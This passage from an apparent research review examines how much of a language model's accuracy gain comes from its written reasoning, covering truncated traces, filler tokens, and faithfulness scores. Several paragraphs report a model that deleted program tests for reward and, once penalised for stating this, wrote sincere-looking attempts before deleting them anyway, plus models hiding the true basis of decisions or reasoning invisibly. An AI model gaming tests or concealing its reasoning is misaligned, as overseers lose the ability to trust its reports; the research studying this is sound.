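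Shuffling all the tokens in the model's own trace gave 53.0%, which kept about a third of the gain even though the argument was no longer readable. Perhaps the model could still detect which answer the trace mentioned most.

The way researchers extract the model's answer can also distort the measured gain. Qwen3-8B did worse with its full trace than with 90% of it. In 27% of cases it used a LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer, and in most of those cases the probabilities favoured option A. Ballon and colleagues measured a gain of 18 points for this model on MMLU-Pro. Carlon and colleagues used the answers it gave naturally after a full trace and found a gain of 29 points, though on a sample of the questions. A prefix that added 15 points would recover 83% of the 18-point gain but 52% of the 29-point gain.

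Cutting a long trace short also underestimates how accurate the model could be with the same number of tokens. Carlon and colleagues tested this on the gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high effort settings. They compared each complete low- or medium-effort trace with an equally long opening of a high-effort trace on the same question. The complete traces were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points. On open-ended mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 61.2% with complete low-effort traces and 19.2% with high-effort openings of the same length.

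Most of the advantage at 512 tokens came from traces that had already finished. When both traces were unfinished, the differences were small and mixed. But in the first 256 tokens, gpt-oss-20b wrote more numbers and mathematical symbols at low effort, and mentioned alternative strategies more often at high effort. A model that is going to write a long trace may start calculating later, which makes its first 512 tokens look less valuable.

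### Training a model to answer when interrupted

In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, Silvestri and Cetin (2026) tried to make models better at using an unfinished trace. One copy of a model writes a complete trace and an answer. A second copy sees only the beginning of that trace, up to a random point, and learns to match the first copy's probability for each possible answer. The training doesn't use the correct answers, so it mainly teaches the model to reach its usual answer from less text.

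The researchers then let the trained models write their own traces under various token limits. The results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K were:

| Token limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 22.7% |
| 128 | 26.3% | 63.5% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| 8,192 | 94.5% | 93.6% |

This experiment did not include direct answering. If the 32-token scores are used as the baseline instead, the share of the gain recovered at 128 tokens rose from about 10% to 58%, while accuracy with a generous token limit hardly changed.

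However, training also shortened the model's average trace for correct answers from 783 tokens to 247, so 128 tokens covered about a sixth of a typical trace before training and about half afterwards. Some of the improvement must come from this. Shorter traces are a weaker explanation for the results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, training raised accuracy on Countdown from 11.7% to 27.2%, although the average trace was still 660 tokens long.

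The model had probably learned to do more of the puzzle without writing it down. Or it may have done some of the work in its reply, which could be up to 200 tokens long. Either way, the skill was fairly specific, because a copy trained on GSM8K scored only 12.6% on Countdown with the same limit.

Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 56.2% on MATH-500 with 8,192 tokens, and 87.8% after training only on Countdown, a number puzzle. That training can hardly have taught it so much competition mathematics, so the original model was probably losing marks because of when or how it gave its answers. Any recovered share calculated from its original scores would partly measure these answering problems.

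Training can lower full accuracy, however. After Qwen3-4B was trained on Dolci, a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy on that set at the largest limit fell from 34.2% to 24.2%, and its traces became about half as long. The model had apparently learned to stop too soon on problems that needed more work.

### Three methods and one multiplication

Early answering, continued sampling, and removing or altering chosen steps each work reasonably well for their intended purpose, but any of them can mislead researchers who use it to find the source of the gain.

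| Method | What it estimates | How it can mislead about the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The accuracy a model can reach from a prefix without writing more | It undervalues plans and partial results, especially if the interruption confuses the model |
| Continued sampling | How much a prefix raises or lowers one attempt's chance of success | It undervalues steps the model needs but reliably gets right |
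| Removing or altering chosen steps | Whether the answer survives with the other steps in place | It undervalues steps whose content appears elsewhere, and overvalues steps if the change itself misleads the model |

Accuracy after a cut can depend greatly on whether the model must answer at once or can continue reasoning. Ballon and colleagues took prefixes from which gpt-oss-20b had given a wrong answer on MMLU-Pro and passed them to gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was right 17.7% of the time when it had to answer at once, and 61.1% of the time when it could continue. It may often have solved the problem without using the prefix. But the prefix had some influence, because across all the pairs of models tested, continuing helped less when the prefix was longer.

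The problem with continued sampling is clearest in the multiplication 3773 × 6821. Zhu and colleagues' small model almost always got such products right when it wrote out the steps (23 for this one). It always failed without them, so the gain was close to 100 percentage points.

Under continued sampling, the potential would be nearly 100% before the first step and stay there after each step, because the model reliably writes the rest. This flat curve would suggest that no step contributes anything, although the model can't do the multiplication without the steps.

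Let d be the model's accuracy on a question with direct answering, and f its accuracy with a trace. The gain is f − d. The potential at any point in a trace is the model's chance of answering correctly when sampling continues from there. On a trace that ends correctly, the potential starts at f and ends at 1, so its net change is 1 − f. If d is 0.02 and f is 0.98, the gain is 96 points, but the net change in potential is only two points. The more accurate the model is with a trace, the smaller this net change is.

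Continued sampling therefore explains why one of a model's attempts succeeds where others fail, not why writing a trace beats answering directly. The sharp rises that Bachmann and colleagues found are good evidence about which steps are difficult, but they can't show that the model could have skipped the other steps.

Early answering would give almost the opposite result for the same multiplication. A model made to answer right after the four partial products would still have three long additions to do at once, and would probably fail. Accuracy might stay near zero until the last sum or two, so the final steps would appear to produce the entire gain, even though they are useless without the partial products.

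If researchers instead deleted one digit step from the finished trace, the model could still read 25,735,633 from the last line, so only that line would seem to matter. Three sound experiments on one short trace could therefore suggest that no step matters, that the last few do, or that only the line stating the answer does, even though the model needed to write nearly all the steps.

Deletion and early answering disagree in a different way when a trace derives its answer twice. Deleting either derivation alone leaves the other in place, so both look useless. Early answering makes whichever derivation comes first look essential and the later one look redundant.

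One way to divide the credit is with Shapley values, from game theory. Lanham and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis by Leo Gao that used them to find which tokens in a trace matter most. A step's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the steps. If two interchangeable derivations together raise accuracy by 60 points, each gets 30. But a trace with 23 steps has more than eight million possible subsets, so researchers would have to estimate the values from a sample. Most of those subsets would also be disjointed texts unlike anything the model normally reads.

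### How to measure the recovered share

A good measurement would start with a task where the gain is large and an open-weight model whose direct answers contain no hidden reasoning. The researchers would train a copy of the model to answer from trace prefixes of random length, including no trace at all, and check that its accuracy with the complete trace had not changed. A low score with no trace or a partial one would then be less likely to mean that the model was just bad at answering on demand.

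Both copies should then read the same traces, written by the original model. Silvestri and Cetin let each model write its own. That is the natural way to test for token savings, but it doesn't separate using the text better from writing less of it. The reply should be limited to the answer. The researchers should cut traces between steps, and report finished traces and prefixes that already state the answer separately from the rest.

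The trained copy might still learn to do more of the problem internally, so its recovered share might not describe the original model. The copy's share would estimate how much a model can gain from the prefix after training, whereas the original's share measures what it gains without that training. If the first fifth of each trace recovered 20% of the gain for the original and 70% for the copy, most of the original's shortfall would come from its inability to use the prefix.

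To test whether a few steps are enough, researchers would need to delete all the others at once. They should choose which steps to keep without using the correct answer, and compare them with randomly chosen steps of the same total length. Steps that merely state the answer should be counted separately, since keeping one would recover nearly all of the gain without showing how the model reached that answer.

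Sampling continuations from the same cuts would then help distinguish hard steps from routine ones. If early-answering accuracy jumps after a step but the potential stays flat, the model needs to write that step but seldom gets it wrong. If both jump, many of the model's other attempts would have missed the step.

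## What diminishing returns in reasoning length do and do not show

Accuracy usually rises quickly with the first few hundred tokens of reasoning and more slowly after that, as it did under Carlon and colleagues' token limits. Accuracy can level off in this way even when a model needs every token it writes, so the slowdown doesn't show that the later text is mostly padding, or that it isn't a true account of how the model reached its answer.

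### A curve that flattens without waste

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems. It solves 40 directly. Another 30 need 500 tokens of reasoning, six need 2,000, and four need 8,000. It never solves the other 20. It stops writing as soon as it solves a problem, so the traces for solved problems contain no wasted tokens. Its accuracy is 40% with direct answering and 80% with full traces, a gain of 40 points.

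| Token limit | Problems solved | Recovered share | Problems added per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% | – |
| 500 | 70 | 75% | 60 |
| 2,000 | 76 | 90% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 100% | 0.7 |

Raising the limit from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens adds about a ninetieth as many solved problems per token as the first 500 tokens did. But cutting every trace to half its own length recovers none of the gain over direct answering, because the model then has 250 tokens for the problems that need 500, 1,000 for those that need 2,000, and 4,000 for those that need 8,000. The first 500 tokens are all of the reasoning for 30 of the problems, even though they are a small part of the 8,000-token limit.

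Now suppose the model writes 8,000 tokens on every problem, and keeps checking and repeating itself after it has the answer. The table stays the same, because the model still has the answer to 70 problems by token 500. But half of each trace is now 4,000 tokens, which is enough for all but four of the 80 problems the model solves, so cutting the traces in half keeps 90% of the gain. The model writes 640,000 tokens on those 80 problems, and only 59,000 (9%) come before it has the answer.

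The general form needs two lengths for each problem. Let L be the number of tokens the problem needs, which is zero if the model can solve it directly and infinite if it never can. Let T be the number of tokens the model actually writes. If a model answers correctly whenever it has written at least L tokens, then:

accuracy with a limit of t tokens = share of problems with L ≤ t

accuracy with a fraction p of each trace = share of problems with L ≤ p × T

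The first formula depends on how the needed lengths are distributed, so the curve flattens when few problems need long traces, whatever the model does after it has the answer. The second also depends on how long the model keeps writing after that point. If it always stops as soon as it has the answer, T equals L, and accuracy stays at the direct level until p reaches 100%.

Diminishing returns therefore depend partly on the test. On a harder set, perhaps only one problem needs 500 tokens, six need 2,000 and 33 need 8,000. The gain is still 40 points, but 500 tokens now recover only 2.5% of it. Returns also increase with length, from two extra problems solved per 1,000 tokens to four and then 5.5, although the model reasons as before.

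Real models sometimes guess correctly when interrupted or abandon a correct answer, but their reasoning length does vary widely across problems. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) ran Qwen3-32B three times on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. On the 18 problems it solved every time, its average trace length per problem ranged from about 3,200 to 20,400 tokens. On the five it never solved, its traces averaged about 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768.

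### How much text comes after the answer

Luo and Chen also measured how much of a trace comes after the correct answer first appears, both in ordinary runs and with a method that makes the model write less. In their method, a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the trace so far at every token. It reads it once with an instruction to go straight to the answer and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The method then adjusts the large model's logits:

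adjusted logits = large model's logits + 5 × (small model's logits when brief − small model's logits when thorough)

This makes words that open another round of checking, such as "But", less likely. On 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, it cut reasoning tokens by 31%. Accuracy changed by −0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +1.0. When Luo and Chen applied adjustments of the same size to randomly chosen words, reasoning length hardly changed.

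The table gives average token counts before and after the answer first appears, for runs that ended correctly under both conditions. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

| Test | Ordinary: before | Ordinary: after | Ordinary: share after | Shortened: before | Shortened: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5,751 | 3,301 | 36% | 5,186 | 1,474 |
| AIME 2025 | 6,310 | 3,700 | 37% | 5,183 | 1,630 |
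| HMMT, February 2025 | 4,000 | 4,973 | 55% | 3,573 | 1,382 |
| AMC 2023 | 1,880 | 3,974 | 68% | 1,666 | 2,330 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2,833 | 2,799 | 50% | 1,991 | 1,179 |
| OlympiadBench | 1,525 | 8,639 | 85% | 1,014 | 7,029 |

So Qwen3-32B falls between the two imaginary models. It doesn't stop when it has the answer, but on the AIME problems nearly two thirds of the trace comes first. Between 65% and 89% of the removed tokens came after the answer. (The OlympiadBench and HMMT rows rest on only about 20 runs each.)

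One AIME 2025 problem shows what this later text can look like. The task is to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be greater than 16, so it can only be 28 or 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

Qwen3-32B reached the answer, 70, after about 1,000 tokens, then wrote another 2,369. It used some of these to test the answer by substituting both bases and confirming that the division worked. Most of the rest went over the divisors of 56 again or repeated the derivation. The shortened run wrote only 523 tokens after reaching the answer.

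However, Luo and Chen's way of dividing a trace understates how useful checking is. If a check corrects a wrong answer, the right answer first appears after the check, so the check counts as text before the answer. The text after the first right answer can then contain only confirmations and detours that still ended in the right answer, because the analysis leaves out runs that ended wrong.

One of the shortened AIME runs contains such a useful check. The model solved 34y² − y − 32 = 0 and at first rejected the positive root, because its rounded value seemed to fall on an endpoint that the problem excluded. The model then calculated the root exactly, found that it was allowed, and included it in the final sum, which was correct.

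The nearly unchanged accuracy is also the net result of gains and losses on different problems. On AIME 2025, the shorter traces lost six correct runs on three problems and gained six on five others. Some of the gains may come from runs that no longer hit the token limit, which counts as a wrong answer, since the share of runs that hit it fell from 13% to 1%. On one problem the model went from three correct runs to none, and two other shortening methods left it with only one. Some problems may well need the longer trace, though three runs per problem are too few to be sure.

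Stronger shortening removed something the model needed. When a 1.7B model replaced the 0.6B one, traces on AIME 2025 became 58% shorter and accuracy fell by 22 points. Accuracy also depends on what a method removes. Banning 17 words, including "wait" and "but", shortened the traces by 23% and lowered accuracy by 14 points.

### What a longer trace adds

Comparing long and short traces directly is misleading because models write more when they have trouble with a problem. In raw samples from Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) removed most of this effect by comparing traces that followed the same plan.

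The researchers sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter traces with ones at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether both traces in a pair followed the same plan, with their numbers hidden. The researchers repeated the judging with Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the difference in accuracy on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Models | Longer minus shorter, first judge | Longer minus shorter, Claude Opus 4.8 |
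|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by its developer | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

Most reasoning models got essentially no benefit from a longer version of the same plan. The DeepSeek models were an exception, but models that others had trained in a similar way on the same base showed no such effect. For models not trained to reason, the result depends on the judge. On GSM8K, some of these models did benefit from length, and a 7B Mistral model gained 7.9 points.

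Wang and Reid also had a language model label the extra text without telling the model which trace was right. Elaborating and restating were no more common when the longer trace was right than when it was wrong. Checking was more common when the longer trace was right, both for the DeepSeek models and for other reasoning models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that extra length helps when it contains checks, but not when it only adds words to the same steps.

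These results don't show that long reasoning is useless. Both traces in a pair are complete, so even the shorter one may contain thousands of tokens. Holding the plan fixed also excludes trying a second plan after the first has failed, which is one of the main things extra length allows. In the 100-problem example, the four hardest problems might take 8,000 tokens because the model has to try several approaches, and a comparison within one approach would miss this.

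In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote traces instead of sampling them. They produced a concise and a verbose version of each trace with the same facts and operations, replaced the numbers with placeholders, and had four models answer from each version. The models typically scored one to four points higher with the verbose version, but many of the intervals included zero.

The paper also counts 25 of 32 combinations of model and test as positive according to at least one of two methods for checking that the versions were equivalent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods applied to 20 of the combinations and only one applied to the other 12, so independent coin flips would produce about 21 positives.

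Some individual results were large, but in both directions. The verbose version raised OLMo-2-7B's score by 28 points on a task of joining letters from several words, and lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 21 points on a coin-flipping task.

Hiding the numbers probably favours the verbose version as well, because it still describes in words what the model should calculate, while a concise trace made mostly of equations becomes a string of placeholders. Length alone had little effect in another experiment, where padding a concise trace with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points across six models.

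### A short trace written afresh

Asking the model for a different kind of trace can also shorten its reasoning. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step in at most five words per step, and included worked examples in that style. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored about 53% with direct answering, 95% with ordinary traces of about 200 tokens, and 91% with these short drafts of about 44 tokens. The drafts recovered roughly 90% of the gain with about a fifth of the tokens.

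A draft for a simple word problem might contain only "20 − x = 12; x = 8". It keeps the equations and drops the sentences around them, much like the multiplication traces that Zhu and colleagues stripped of words. Good results from such drafts therefore don't mean that the first fifth of an ordinary trace would have done as well, or that the other four fifths did nothing.

The method worked much worse without the worked examples. Current reasoning models also vary in how closely they follow a request to be brief. In Luo and Chen's tests on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, such a request shortened Qwen3-32B's traces by 29% but EXAONE-4.0-32B's by only 8%. If a model doesn't follow the request, its long traces are weak evidence that it needs the length.

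### Slower gains from real reasoning

Even when one model's returns diminish on one set of problems, the later text may be an accurate record of useful work. Returns often diminish because few errors are left to correct. Qwen3-32B scored 96.7% on AMC 2023 in Luo and Chen's ordinary runs, so further reasoning could have added at most 3.3 points.

Wang and Reid saw the same ceiling effect when they repeated their rewriting test with the numbers visible. The rewritten trace contained the correct answer in 60–80% of cases. In those cases, models scored close to 100% with either version, which left almost no difference to measure. When the answer was absent, the verbose version's advantage was larger in 29 of 32 comparisons.

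Repeated checking also gives diminishing returns, even when every check is equally thorough. Suppose a model gets 16 answers out of 100 wrong, and each check corrects half of the remaining errors. The first check adds eight percentage points to accuracy, the second four, the third two and the fourth one. The trace may be an accurate record of all four. In practice, later checks probably correct even fewer errors, because a model that misses a mistake once is likely to miss it again.

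Trying new approaches works similarly. If each approach has a 30% chance of success, the first solves 30 problems out of 100, the second solves 21 of the remaining 70, and the third solves about 15 of the remaining 49. A failed approach adds nothing to the score, but if the model tried it, a trace that left it out would be a less accurate account of what the model did.

### Text that no longer does any work

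One explanation for a flattening curve is relevant to faithfulness. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that reinforcement learning can leave text in a model's traces after that text has stopped being useful, much as evolution leaves vestigial organs.

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning has a model write many traces, scores the final answers, and changes the model's parameters like this:

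change in parameters ∝ (reward − average reward) × sum over tokens of the gradient of log P(token | earlier text)

The first factor is the same for every token in a trace. If the answer gets a high reward, the update makes all the text before it more likely, including sentences that contributed nothing. Over many traces, the updates to text that never affects the reward roughly cancel out, so this is a better explanation of why useless text persists than of why it appeared. Some of that text probably comes from the model's earlier training, and some may once have been useful.

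The essay illustrates the second possibility with a model that decides on loan applications and earns a reward for following a rule it hasn't been given, such as approving Canadians. Early in training, a trace that happens to mention that the applicant is Canadian may lead the model to approve the loan. That earns a reward, so such traces become more common. Eventually, the model may learn to link nationality to approval internally. Mentioning that the applicant is Canadian then makes no difference to the decision, but the reward doesn't encourage the model to stop.

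Andy Arditi, who had trained such a model with colleagues, tested whether it still needed its reasoning. The model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. When made to answer at once, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with its original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a decision. Arditi concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

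The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. The trace still added 18 to 26 points, and guessing would score about 50% if approvals and rejections were equally common. Measured from that baseline, direct answering gained only about half to two thirds as much as answering with a trace. The unfamiliar format may explain the remaining gap. The result does show that the model had learned much of the rule internally.

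Vestigial text can still contain the true reason for a decision, such as the fact that an approved applicant is Canadian. In other cases, training removes the true reason. Arditi and colleagues also tried a rule that rewarded approving applicants with a negative net income. A model that discusses income will normally favour higher-income applicants, which is wrong under this rule, so reinforcement learning discouraged such traces. The model learned the rule but tended to write about things other than income.

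The essay offers a similar explanation for an OpenAI experiment in which a model could earn its reward by deleting the tests for a program. When training penalised traces that mentioned this plan, the model began to write long, apparently sincere attempts at the problem, and then deleted the tests anyway. The essay speculates that these attempts were left over from earlier training, when the model really was trying to solve the problem. If so, the trace would contain pages of ordinary work unrelated to what the model was about to do.

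A commenter on the essay suggested that penalising length during training would remove most vestigial text, and the author agreed that it probably would. One possible drawback, raised in both the essay and the comments, is that the model might learn to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words. In the loan example, the penalty might also lead the model to write nothing, leaving a reader with no clues.

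Luo and Chen's results suggest that training with a length penalty still leaves text a model doesn't need. They applied their method to a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had already trained with such a penalty. On OlympiadBench, this version averaged 5,718 tokens and scored 64.7%, compared with 12,246 tokens and 70.7% for the original. Their method then removed another 42%, while accuracy changed by −1.3 points, with an interval from −4.7 to +1.7. So the penalty may have lowered accuracy somewhat and still left a good deal of removable text, though some of that text may have been real checking.

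### Measuring faithfulness and efficiency separately

We can't tell from a flat curve whether the extra reasoning serves no purpose or is a careful check that found nothing wrong. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) try to separate unfaithfulness from inefficiency by scoring each trace separately on each.

A language model first turns the trace into a graph. The graph links each step to its support, a set of just enough earlier steps to derive it, given the problem. Steps that lead to the final answer through these links are called answer-reaching, and the others are called off-path.

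Liu and colleagues then measure how strongly the model's predictions for each step depend on earlier text. They compare the predictions it makes when it sees only the problem, when it also sees the step's support, and when it sees everything written so far:

supported dependence = KL divergence between predictions with the support and predictions with the problem alone

unsupported dependence = KL divergence between predictions with all earlier text and predictions with the support

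They add these up over all steps and the final answer. Unfaithfulness is the unsupported share of the total, and inefficiency is the share that belongs to off-path steps. An invented trace with a total of 100 units might look like this:

| | Answer-reaching steps and answer | Off-path steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported dependence** | 60 | 25 |
| **Unsupported dependence** | 10 | 5 |

The trace's unfaithfulness is 15% and its inefficiency is 30%. If the other values stay the same, deleting the off-path steps reduces inefficiency to zero but unfaithfulness only to 10/70, or about 14%. Another trace might have no off-path steps, and so be efficient, but still be unfaithful because it depends heavily on text that its argument never uses. A trace can also be faithful but inefficient.

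This narrow meaning of faithfulness compares the links a reader would find in the text with the links in the model's predictions, not with the model's internal computation. In one test, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B an answer, told it that an expert had endorsed the answer, and told it to hide that it had received this information. On MATH, the unfaithfulness score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% for the final answer but fell slightly, from 17.7% to 17.2%, for the whole trace. The score can detect a hidden influence near the answer, but a low score for a whole trace doesn't rule one out.

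Instructions had a clearer effect on the inefficiency score. Asking the model to avoid unnecessary work lowered it from 36% to 18% on MATH, and asking it to expand on its off-path steps raised it to 49%.

Neither the unfaithfulness score nor the inefficiency score reliably indicated whether an answer was correct. For Qwen3-30B, traces with wrong answers tended to be somewhat more unfaithful on two mathematics tests and somewhat less unfaithful on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Inefficiency had no consistent link with correctness either. Removing all off-path steps and asking for the answer again changed accuracy by at most half a point in eight of ten combinations of model and test.

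That fits the idea that much of a trace is dispensable once it is finished, but off-path steps can still be useful. A check that confirms an earlier result supports no later step, so it will normally be off-path in the graph, as will any approach the model tried and abandoned. Liu and colleagues also tested models without special training in reasoning, mostly on short traces in a prescribed format. The traces on MATH averaged about 600 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model often writes.

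Their training experiments provide some evidence that efficiency and faithfulness can change separately. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions with the off-path steps removed, and also rewarded it for making each step predictable from its support. After training, inefficiency on MATH fell from 13.3% to 11.8%, while unfaithfulness rose from 17.3% to 18.3%, an increase small enough to be noise. On Omni-MATH-2, which is harder, both fell.

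## How much of the work is done inside the model rather than in the text

A model may keep most of its gain with only a small part of its trace for any of three reasons. It may have had the answer before it wrote anything. It may have used the extra tokens for more computation, whatever the words were. Or the short text may have contained everything the model needed.

Researchers can roughly separate these explanations by comparing direct answering, the partial trace, and filler tokens of the same length, such as a row of dots. In the earlier example, the model scores 40% directly, 80% with its full trace and 70% with part of it. If it scores 45% when dots replace that part, then five of the 30 points that the partial trace adds come from extra computing time and 25 come from the content of the text. The 40% that the model already knew isn't part of the gain.

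Ballon and colleagues' test with random tokens came close to this comparison, and extra length explained none of gpt-oss-20b's gain.

A model may have worked out an answer internally and still fail to give it when told to answer at once. A few words may also help only because they prompt the model to start reasoning, not because they contain anything useful about the question.

### Filler tokens from 2023 to 2026

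In the first tests of filler, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it than with direct answering, as Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) note in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They warn against assuming the same of larger models. They also got small transformers to use filler, but this took special training on tasks whose steps can run in parallel, according to Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) in *Reading Between the Dots*.

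That restriction fits the argument about serial computation. Because the dots are fixed in advance, they allow more parallel computation but don't lengthen the unwritten serial computation that Sheffield and colleagues try to measure.

By 2025 some large models no longer needed special training to benefit from filler. According to Brauer and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On questions that link three facts, 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Greenblatt also found that repeating the question can help.

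Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The two tasks were arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten solved examples. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, filler |
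|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Baherwani and colleagues describe these improvements as small compared with the gain from a written chain of thought. They don't list scores with a full trace, but no score can exceed 100%, which limits the possible gain. For Opus 4.5, filler must recover at least 21% of that gain on arithmetic and 35% on multiplication, shares that are not negligible but are far from most of it.

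The same calculation for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic gives at least 78%, which would mean counting to 100 works nearly as well as reasoning. That figure is probably misleading. Baherwani and colleagues couldn't insert the filler into this model's reply, so the model had to write it, and they warn that this may have affected which answers they could use. The error margin on the 91.7% score implies that it is based on only about 80 answers, compared with 1,000 for most of the other scores. If the model followed the instructions mainly on easy problems, its score would be too high.

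Zhu and colleagues' small model failed completely at multiplying numbers this large unless it wrote out every step. Without filler, Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, got 99.3% right through an online service and 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves. Hidden reasoning is unlikely to explain the second score. So one model can do a calculation internally that another has to write out.

The same Qwen model scored 18.9% on nested arithmetic through the online service and close to zero when run locally. The contrast between multiplication and nested arithmetic also fits the serial argument, because a model can work out the parts of a product in parallel, whereas each nested operation needs the result of the one inside it. GPT-5.5 is nearly perfect at both tasks, but outsiders can't confirm that switching reasoning off stops all hidden reasoning.

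### What the model does with the dots

Brauer and colleagues studied two open-weight models on tasks with known intermediate results. In one task, the model adds the atomic numbers of two elements. In another, it solves a chain of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. It has to work out that da is 81 to get the answer, 164. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with filler.

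| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54 → 72 | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Give a letter from a name the model must recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at the dots with the logit lens, a method that translates a model's internal state at a given layer into the tokens it most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first fact tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

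The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information. They copied the stored contents of the dots from one question to a second that added the same number to a different fact. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time. In the equation task, it rose from 236th to 15th place and became the answer 6.4% of the time.

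This is good evidence that the model does some of its work at the dots, though it evidently gets much of the answer from elsewhere. Where it does the work also matters. For the first of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where that fact was easiest to read had 93% of the effect of copying the whole row.

The same method shows how filler differs from a written trace. In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when DeepSeek V3 answered directly. With a written trace, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots therefore seem to give the model more room for its ordinary single pass rather than replace step-by-step work. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers only one task.

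Filler also helps in ways other than giving the model more computing time. Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from receiving any information about the question, and the filler still helped on multiplication without solved examples. The model can't have used those tokens to work out the product, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

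Filler can also lower accuracy. Lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to nearly zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long replies. Researchers who use filler to estimate computing time should therefore try several kinds and check that the model still answers in the usual form.

Training may not easily increase this kind of internal work. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B with filler. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, but they gave it no lasting advantage at test time.

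### Answers the model already has

On easier questions, a model may not need computing time or text. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested this with eight models on multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school reasoning and science. After each step of a trace, they asked for an answer and recorded the probability of the one the model eventually gave:

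confidence after step i = P(final answer | question, steps 1 to i)

If confidence starts high and stays flat, the trace probably follows an answer the model already had. If it rises, the trace may be helping the model reach the answer.

The full trace changed the initial answer in 25% of cases for models trained only to follow instructions, 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and 65% for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When the models trained with reinforcement learning changed an answer, they were more likely to correct a mistake than the models trained only to follow instructions.

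Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their traces. These models may instead simply be bad at answering without a trace, since they learned from examples that always included reasoning. If a model chose its first answer at random from four options, that answer would differ from its final one about 75% of the time. The distilled models' first and final answers differed 65% of the time, which isn't far below this, and these models started out much less certain than the others.

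Difficulty also matters. Instruction-tuned models' confidence stayed mostly flat on everyday questions but moved more on GPQA's harder science questions, and the same was true of Qwen3-32B. However, the researchers mainly chose tasks on which earlier work had found little or no gain from a chain of thought. The flat curves show, unsurprisingly, that models can often already produce the answer when the gain is small. They don't explain where a large gain comes from.

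The distilled models' confidence often jumped at the final step of the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the entire trace was necessary. But the final step usually states the answer, and that alone could have caused the jump.

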